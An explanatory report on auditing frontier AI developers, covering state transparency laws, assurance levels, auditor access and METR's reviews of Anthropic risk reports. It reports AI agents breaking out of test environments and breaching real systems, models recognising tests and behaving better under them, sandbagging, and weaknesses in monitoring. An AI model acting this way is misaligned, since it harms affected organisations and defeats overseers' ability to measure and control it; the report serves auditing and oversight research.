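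Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Smaller developers need only give a website, a means of contact, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how much third-party evaluators were involved. A system card or model card that includes the required information can serve as the report.

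Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. California's public-records law does not apply to these reports. From January 2027, the office will give the governor and legislature an annual anonymised summary of incidents.

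Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the underlying concern permits, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the differences, which are mostly in reporting and enforcement.

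| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
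| Ownership | No filing | Large private developers name everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more |
| First summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 |

A large developer must include the ownership details in a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The New York office can also write rules that require more information, including what happened after an incident, so developers' duties there could grow without a new law. California's act gives its office no such general power.

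Legislators in both states made modest claims about what these measures would achieve. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's statement that the aim is more transparency and that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) introduced the design's slogan, "trust but verify", a few months before SB 53 passed. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong measures, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The law relies on companies, which have most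 of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives public bodies a role in checking what the companies say.

SB 53 does less to have disclosures checked than to require them. It directs the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but doesn't give the office a right to inspect a model or demand the tests behind a summary. The attorney general can sue, and might obtain such evidence that way. A company has to describe its approach to third-party assessment, but the act doesn't require it to hire an assessor, whereas Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but say that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.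 One member of their writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under SB 53, the state's AI safety law. That is unsurprising, because the law's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind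 SB 53 and an earlier, broader bill that the governor vetoed, regards the gap as a mistake.

New York's faster deadline would probably have made no difference, because its definition of a critical safety incident is almost the same. GovAI adds that the public learned of this and other recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and their victims. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

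### What published material leaves out

Brundage and colleagues argue that people who read only what companies publish will often trust the most capable models and their developers too much or too little. One reason they give is that some secrecy is legitimate. Developers already withhold details of how someone might use their models to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and a detailed account of a safeguard can help an attacker get around it.

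Security concerns don't justify every omission, however. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index disclosed how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues note that these included Anthropic and Google, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Companies can evidently publish a useful outline of a security measure safely, even if they can't safely publish the details.

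Much of what companies do publish also takes expertise to interpret. A hospital manager who learns that a model scored 80 per cent on a test of medical knowledge can't tell whether the test resembles the work in her emergency department. An expert might see that it doesn't, but would still want to know the exact test conditions, which published reports seldom give.

Companies also choose which results to show. Suppose a triage tool really catches 90 per cent of urgent patients, and the vendor tests it on ten separate groups of 100 such patients. There is about a 45 per cent chance that at least one group will show a rate of 95 per cent or better by luck alone. The vendor can publish that result without saying anything false. A reader would need to know about the other nine tests to interpret it, and buyers can draw the right conclusion from a vendor's failure to disclose something only if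 they know what was left out.

Disclosure can also become a formality. The shortest transparency report that SB 53 allows contains nothing about safety. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle of the 2025 Index. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score and gain little from a very good one. If so, requiring companies to disclose more items would mostly just lengthen their reports.

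Brundage and colleagues expect the gap between public and private knowledge to widen. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house or offer them only to selected customers, where outsiders can't test them. As criminals and governments misuse AI, companies may publish less about its risks. Systems are also becoming more complicated, so it is harder to tell from an answer how a system reached it, and some systems may deceive their testers or deliberately do badly on a test.

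Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in its conclusion. But their argument is convincing for claims about what happens inside a company. No published document can show that staff follow the safety framework, or that managers didn't press the safety team to finish early. A recent case supports this argument. When the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, examples missing from the public version led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

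The argument is less convincing for claims that outsiders can test on the product. A hospital that runs the triage tool on its own records can learn how often the tool fails there without seeing the vendor's files. But most of what worries Brundage and colleagues about frontier developers can't be tested this way, and an auditor with private access does seem necessary for those claims.

### What publication does without an audit

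For the Index, companies released new information because researchers asked for it and planned to publish the answers. One company's disclosure can also prompt others to look for similar problems. Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's breach became public, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody, including auditors, had previously discovered or disclosed. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting that goes beyond the frontier companies. They point to an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. There may be no developer in a position to notice and report such an attack.

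Developers that publish false statements also face legal risk. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large frontier developers to make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. An honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation. A company that breaks its framework is also liable, so a promise that used to be voluntary now has some legal force. The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit may deter more than the fine.

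Someone first has to discover that the statement was false. Outsiders can sometimes do this by testing the product, but employees are the most likely source for internal matters. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who work on safety incidents for telling the authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report inside the company. These protections help when an employee knows of a lie and is willing to report it, but not when everyone inside has missed a mistake, which an outside auditor might catch.

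The rule also works only against statements specific enough to be false. The attorney general can enforce a company's promise to pause deployment when a model passes a named test, but can do very little with a promise to take "appropriate measures". Singer and colleagues list the frameworks' level of detail among the choices that California has yet to settle.

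## How an AI audit is carried out

An audit follows much the same steps for a hospital's triage tool as for a company that trains the most capable models, though the time and money involved differ enormously. Brundage and colleagues describe these steps most fully in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The evaluation group METR has tried parts of the process they describe on companies.

### Terms, criteria and scope

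An audit starts with a contract, which should settle what the auditor may examine, which questions she has to answer, who will read the result, and whether the company can stop her from publishing it. AI developers and outside testers usually negotiate these terms case by case and keep them confidential, so readers can't tell what a tester had to concede. OpenAI has published excerpts from the agreements it uses for testing before release. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends baseline terms in a standard called AEF-1, including that the tester's pay should not depend on the result.

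The auditor also needs criteria for a good result before she sees any results. These can come from laws, international standards, industry practice or the company's own promises. Frontier models do not yet have an agreed set of criteria detailed enough to audit against. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors register their questions, measures and pass marks in advance, as many scientists do. Suppose the triage auditor writes down that the tool must catch 90 per cent of urgent patients in every age group. If it then catches only 75 per cent of those over eighty, the vendor will find it hard to persuade her to lower the pass mark to 70.

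An audit's scope is the set of products, risks and parts of the company that it covers. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues propose four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They want auditors to examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

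The scope of an audit needs to be flexible. If the auditor of a triage tool learns in week three that the night staff use a cut-down version, she should be free to test that version too. If the company can hold her to a narrow contract, it may technically keep its promises while its worst problem goes unaudited.

### Gathering the evidence

The auditor then sends the company a list of requests. For the triage tool, she might ask for test logs, the names of the hospitals whose records the vendor trained on, customer complaints, and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. She should count any refusal without a good reason against the company, as Brundage and colleagues recommend by analogy with financial auditing.

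Preparing evidence for an outside auditor can expose problems before the auditor reads any of it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

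In the technical part of an audit, the auditor runs tests that the company has not seen. She also repeats some of the company's own tests to check that its staff ran them as described. With a frontier model, she plays the part of an attacker (red-teaming) and switches off the safety filters to see what the underlying model would do if the filters failed. She also has to confirm that the version she is testing is the one customers use.

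An auditor uses documents and interviews to check whether people follow the company's procedures. If a policy forbids any release until the safety team has signed a form, she has to check the forms and ask the engineers to find out whether anyone waited for the signature. She rarely has time to read everything, so she takes samples, which can miss problems. Suppose managers granted 200 exceptions to a safety rule last year and 10 were unjustified. If she picks 20 at random, there is a 34 per cent chance that she sees none of the 10. Picking 60 would reduce that to below 3 per cent but take three times the work.

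### From draft to expiry

The company sees a draft of the audit report before anyone else. It may correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor overlooked, and respond to the preliminary conclusions. This is fair to the company, but it also creates an opportunity to bargain with the auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose limiting the company's comments to fixed points in the process, recording each objection and the auditor's reply, and sending unresolved disputes to something like arbitration.

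METR has kept such changes visible by publishing its reviews from both before and after Anthropic revised its text, so readers can compare them. METR (2026) reviewed a February version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised version that Anthropic sent on March 3. Each published review has an appendix on how they differed. METR (2026) did the same in May for a section on the risks of automating AI research.

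The final report should give the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning behind them. It should also list what the auditor didn't test and why, distinguishing tests skipped for lack of time from tests the company refused to allow.

An auditor who tested version 3.1 of the triage tool knows less about version 3.2. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and want the conclusion to lapse or be reviewed when one of them changes materially. Auditors might re-examine governance and other things that change slowly once or twice a year, and look again after every major release or serious incident, while software monitors the settings that change daily. Nobody has settled which changes are material, though. If every change counted, a vendor that updates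 its product weekly would be under constant audit. Financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, but there is no agreement on how much a model's abilities must grow before an earlier audit is no longer valid.

### How a correct finding can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything she examined and still give readers the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a part, or a simplified version, as enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways it happens.

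*Portfolio blindness* means auditing the most visible product and missing a riskier one. Frontier developers keep many models at once, including research versions and versions for particular customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an internal "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. An auditor who tested only the models available to customers would have missed Anthropic's strongest model.

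*Configuration drift* happens when someone changes the software around a model after the audit, for example by relaxing a filter or giving the model a new tool. The company may not notice. A blog commentary on the same report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (a filter that screens a model's inputs or outputs) and revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk as a result. An auditor who had relied on the company's account of its filters during those months would have made the same mistake.

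Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. A triage tool that occasionally ranks an urgent patient last does limited harm if a nurse sees everyone within the hour. But if a hospital connects the tool to scheduling software that sends low-ranked patients home, the same error could send an urgent patient home, even though both products might have passed their own audits. Conversely, strong controls can make a worrying model fairly safe to use.

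*Mismatched security boundaries* arise when a company poorly protects its laboratory despite protecting its public service well. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the filters that an auditor of the public service judged effective. At least two frontier companies have already had research stolen.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole. The argument is persuasive for frontier developers, but auditing a whole company is slower and more expensive. A narrow audit is still useful if the auditor is strict about the limits of her conclusion.

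### The four AI Assurance Levels

Accountants distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance by how much work supports the auditor's opinion. Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to frontier AI developers with a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels range from the lowest, where the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, to the highest, where she takes almost nothing on trust.

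| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and staff ignoring policy in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
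| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware supply | Completely new methods of evasion |
| Rough cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness forecast, January 2026 | Already possible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

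At AAL-1, the auditor has black-box access, which means she sends requests to several versions of one system and reads the replies, along with the reasoning the model writes out before answering. The company provides an organisation chart, some internal documents and written statements about how it trained the model, and she interviews a few key people. Some professions would not call this an audit. In a sample conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks, though an evaluation this short could miss such evidence.

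An auditor working at AAL-2 has partial access to the model's internals ("gray-box" access) and reads training logs, records of past incidents and the company's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. She reproduces a sample of the company's tests, interviews staff in several departments, and uses statistical signatures to check that the audited model is the deployed one. She bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she gathered herself, but she still assumes that her samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her.

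At AAL-3, the auditor has access to everything, from the weights and training data to internal messages about safety, and reviews big decisions as managers make them. She also tracks how the company uses its computing power, since a major undisclosed training run would leave some of that power unaccounted for. The company is no longer allowed to pay her at this level.

AAL-4 is for readers who suspect the company of cheating. Several independently chosen teams inspect data centres without warning, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and offer bounties to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the standard from arms control, and they think the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

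Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. Even $5 million a year would be 1 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under California's law, and a tiny fraction for the leading companies. But a start-up that sells triage tools might not earn enough from its product to pay for AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the few most advanced.

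### The forecasts eleven months later

The forecast for AAL-2 depended on companies and auditors first investing in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR ran in those two months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents working inside these companies might go rogue. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. According to backlist's summary, *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence for release.

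The pilot tested internal models, which guards against portfolio blindness, and its access went beyond AAL-1 in places. But the assessment window was only one month, and the pilot covered only one type of risk.

METR (2026) carried out a more ordinary engagement in June, testing Claude Mythos 5 before its release. It had API access (the channel customers' software uses to send requests to a model) and a little extra information from Anthropic. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The engagement looks like AAL-1 at most.

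The closest approach to AAL-2 came in November, when Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on that study, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted part of the discussion of what might slow this down.

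The forecast for AAL-2 was about right on access but overestimated breadth, since none of these engagements examined a whole company at that depth. AAL-3 requires a relationship of several years, so an auditor could at most begin one in early 2027.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR had earlier reviewed a similar document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions in pursuit of aims that nobody gave them. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, and Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AAL-1 audits.

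By August 2026 the report had grown to 186 pages, and Anthropic had raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It supported this rating with eight claims. In short, it argued that its models probably could not hide much ability from its tests, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely to affect everything a model did. It also argued that if a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. Some of the monitoring is done afterward, using records of the models' work, while other controls block actions before they happen.

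*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's verdict on this argument. The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their access fell short even of AAL-1, at which the auditor can test the system.

METR's best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. The reason matters because good safeguards might carry over to the next model, whereas the argument from limited ability weakens with every release. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's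 methods would have revealed a higher risk. A pass-or-fail certificate would have recorded METR's agreement that the risk was low, but not its reasons or its doubts about the report.

The examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring were in the internal version but not the public one. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for leaving them out, but the public version still gave too favourable an impression, and an outsider could not have known by how much. Anthropic did disclose some lapses that hinted at the problem, including one, listed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

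Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they kept all their conclusions and made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Even an unused veto is worrying, because readers never learn about the reviews that a company suppressed. The November review had better terms. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

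Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, doubts that outsiders can yet verify much of what companies claim about losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the claims are too high-level and imprecise to prove or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can check their judgement. Anthropic's eight claims partly support her argument, because it is hard to imagine what would refute a statement that something is "somewhat unlikely". But her proposal would not have helped with the withheld examples, which the public could learn about only from somebody who had read them in confidence.

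### A procedure for ordinary products

Most companies that build or buy AI need a cheaper form of assessment. In January 2026, a team at Carnegie Mellon University released a procedure designed for them in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026). The researchers call it assurance and avoid the word "audit", which they associate with punishment after the fact. They want assessors to examine a system's development as well as its performance, to start before the system goes into use, and to help fix the problems they find.

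The procedure has four parts. A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage, from deciding whether the tool is worth building to monitoring it in use. Filling one in for the triage tool might reveal that nobody is assigned to check its accuracy after installation. An interview protocol gives the assessor questions for everyone involved, including managers, developers, the staff who use the system and the people it affects. She rates the answers and the technical evidence against a maturity matrix, a rubric of good practice for each stage. Finally, a report template based partly on business accounting has space for recommended improvements.

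Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two working systems, one that tags documents for a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the procedure is usable in different organisations and finds problems particular to each system. They learned that assessors need room to adapt it and that the timing of an assessment matters.

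The evidence is thin, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The designers carried out both trials themselves, and the six experts gave opinions on the procedure but didn't use it. Two trials also can't show whether a good assessor would have found the same problems without the matrices. Kim and colleagues define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so another department of the same company could apparently qualify. Their materials are free, though, and a hospital could start with the interview questions right away.

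### When a test measures the wrong thing

Every audit depends on its tests, which can go wrong in several ways. A test may lack construct validity, meaning it doesn't measure what the tester thinks it measures. For example, if nurses used to underestimate how ill elderly patients were, a triage tool that repeats their mistake will score well against their old decisions. A test may also lack ecological validity because its conditions are unrealistic. Tidy archived records, for instance, are easier to read than notes typed in a hurry during a night shift.

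Tests also become too easy. METR gave Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do, but could not find one. The problem seems to persist, since the latest survey by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warns that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult. Passing every task shows only the minimum a model can do, so an auditor who wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs tasks that the model fails. One response is to set much harder and messier problems. METR (2026) describes eight open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

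Auditors also have to keep their questions out of the training data. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions without her consent. They also suggest planting distinctive "canary" text among the questions, so the auditor can later check whether a model was trained on it.

Some models can tell that they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *t* of real cases, but recognises a share *r* of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The auditor will measure a rate of

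*m* = (1 − *r*)*t*

If a model's true failure rate is 2 per cent, but it recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves well in those, the auditor measures a rate of 0.4 per cent, or about four failures in 1,000 runs instead of twenty. She can correct for this if she knows what share of tests the model recognises, but small errors in that figure matter. If the model actually recognises 90 per cent of tests, the same four failures imply a true rate of 4 per cent. If it recognises all of them, she learns nothing about how it behaves in real use. A model may also fail on purpose to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging.

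Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR had raised a similar concern in the spring in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was low but worried that test awareness had weakened the evidence.

Auditors can respond by looking inside the model for signs that it is holding back, which requires more than black-box access. They can also make tests resemble ordinary use. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that it had predicted a model's behaviour after release by simulating its deployment, using about 1.3 million conversations. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough for many purposes, but the method could not detect behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. In a service that handles a billion messages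 a day, behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would occur a thousand times a day.

Realistic tests can be dangerous. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5, it left the test connected to the internet, as it normally did at the time. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer connects such tests to the internet by default. When it replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would hold outside a test.

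Real systems can also be mistaken for simulated ones. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own transcripts, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it online, and it broke into real systems.

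## What auditors need to see and how secrets are protected

An auditor who suspects that a model behaves well only because it detects her test has to examine the model's internals, but the company that owns the model may refuse access. The claims she can check depend on how much the company lets her see.

### Four kinds of access

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a system and reads the outputs, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, or some of its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). White-box access covers all the weights and activations, as well as the gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. It also lets the auditor retrain the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous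 AI Audits*, add "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the company's own test results. Interviews with staff serve much the same purpose.

| Access | A claim about the triage tool that it can support | A claim that it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The tool catches 95 per cent of urgent cases in these records | No wording of the notes will make it rank a dying patient last |
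| Grey-box | The tool is less certain when it ranks patients over eighty | Retraining would not bring back a fault that the vendor says it removed |
| White-box | A systematic search found no small edit to the notes that hides an urgent case | The vendor kept the test records out of the training data |
| Documents and staff | The vendor kept the test records out of the training data | The tool works on new patients |

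The labels for levels of access are not standard. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the logs, prompts and records of tool use that a company holds when it runs somebody else's model. By that definition, a hospital has grey-box access to its own triage tool even if it can't see any of the model's activations. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor saw as well as name the category.

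### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every possible input, so a black-box auditor tries the ones she thinks of and may miss an unusual string of characters that triggers a failure. Her tests can reveal faults but can't prove that there are none. She also can't test the model separately from the filters around it.

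Gradients let an auditor search for inputs that break the model instead of guessing. Retraining lets her look for abilities that the developer suppressed but did not remove, since a small number of harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training. Casper and colleagues also describe a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and report that she saw no tailoring. With white-box access, she can train a classifier to read the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics, though she may have built a poor classifier.

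*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as a minimum because it works on any kind of model, exposes fewer secrets and shows how the system behaves in practice. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, who want auditors to keep running black-box tests.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied the dispute quantitatively in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

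One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Seeing the model's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors. That makes sense, because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

Another task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored this on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5 however many queries it made, but its score rose as they gave it deeper access to the model.

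They also tested whether an auditor could tell when four large language models were lying. Access to only the internal layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored slightly higher (0.92) than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers (0.90). But on kinds of lie that the auditors hadn't trained on, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind, more access lowered the score.

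These results support Casper and colleagues on deception but not on simple measures of fairness. They also suggest a compromise, since a company that would never share its weights might agree to share one layer. But Goyal and colleagues didn't test gradient searches or retraining, which matter most for finding dangerous abilities. Evidence in that area is more limited. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier "auditing game" in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only ordinary customer access did not.

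### Why developers resist

Weights and training methods are a developer's most valuable secrets, and even black-box access can expose some of them, because a rival can train an imitation on a model's answers. Logs contain customers' private conversations. Plaintiffs could use a report's list of faults in court. An auditor who works for several developers could reveal one company's plans to another, even by accident.

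Auditors are also targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers found a server that a METR researcher had set up privately, running an app whose login check had silently failed. They stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. In May, while another group was probing METR's systems, a bug in its public transcript viewer exposed unpublished data. The database was not supposed to hold sensitive data but included some output from sensitive models. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR believes no attacker exploited it.

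So developers' fear is reasonable, though no developer seems to have lost any secrets in either incident. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a bigger risk, since AI companies constantly recruit from each other.

### Clean teams, clean rooms and redacted reports

Companies considering a merger often use a "clean team", a small group that reads both sides' confidential files and passes on only summaries. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI audits, in which part of the audit team sees the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

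METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how an auditor can keep its clients' secrets separate. Each non-public model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating the model can see its outputs. They work in a secret copy of METR's code. Staff practise deflecting questions in mock interviews, and METR warns them that even saying they don't have access to a model can reveal something by elimination.

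In a clean room, the auditor works at the company's site on a computer the company controls. She brings her test code, runs it there and leaves with only the notes and results the company has cleared. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts. They also describe a remote version, in which the auditor sends her code to the company's servers and receives the results but never the weights. This needs care because some results would let her reconstruct the weights. They suggest that a company should be able to object to a particular request and have someone else rule on it.

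A company that hosts an investigation can also limit it. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices over six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public. However, the investigators' text, which appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

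The public can learn from a redaction statement of this kind whether the missing material matters, but the statement depends on the auditor's judgement. In its spring pilot with four developers, METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also admits that, partly because it needs good relations with the companies, it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor central.

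Preparing a public version of an audit report takes time. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, spent 100 person-days on its review of Private AI Compute, Google's system for processing personal data confidentially, including 15 on the public summary. The report lists what the firm left out of scope, including the underlying confidential-computing platform.

### Secure enclaves

Clean rooms protect the company's secrets but not the auditor's. If an auditor types test questions into the company's computer, the company could read them and train its models on them. A secure enclave can protect both sides' secrets. It is a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a statement of which software is running, which is called attestation.

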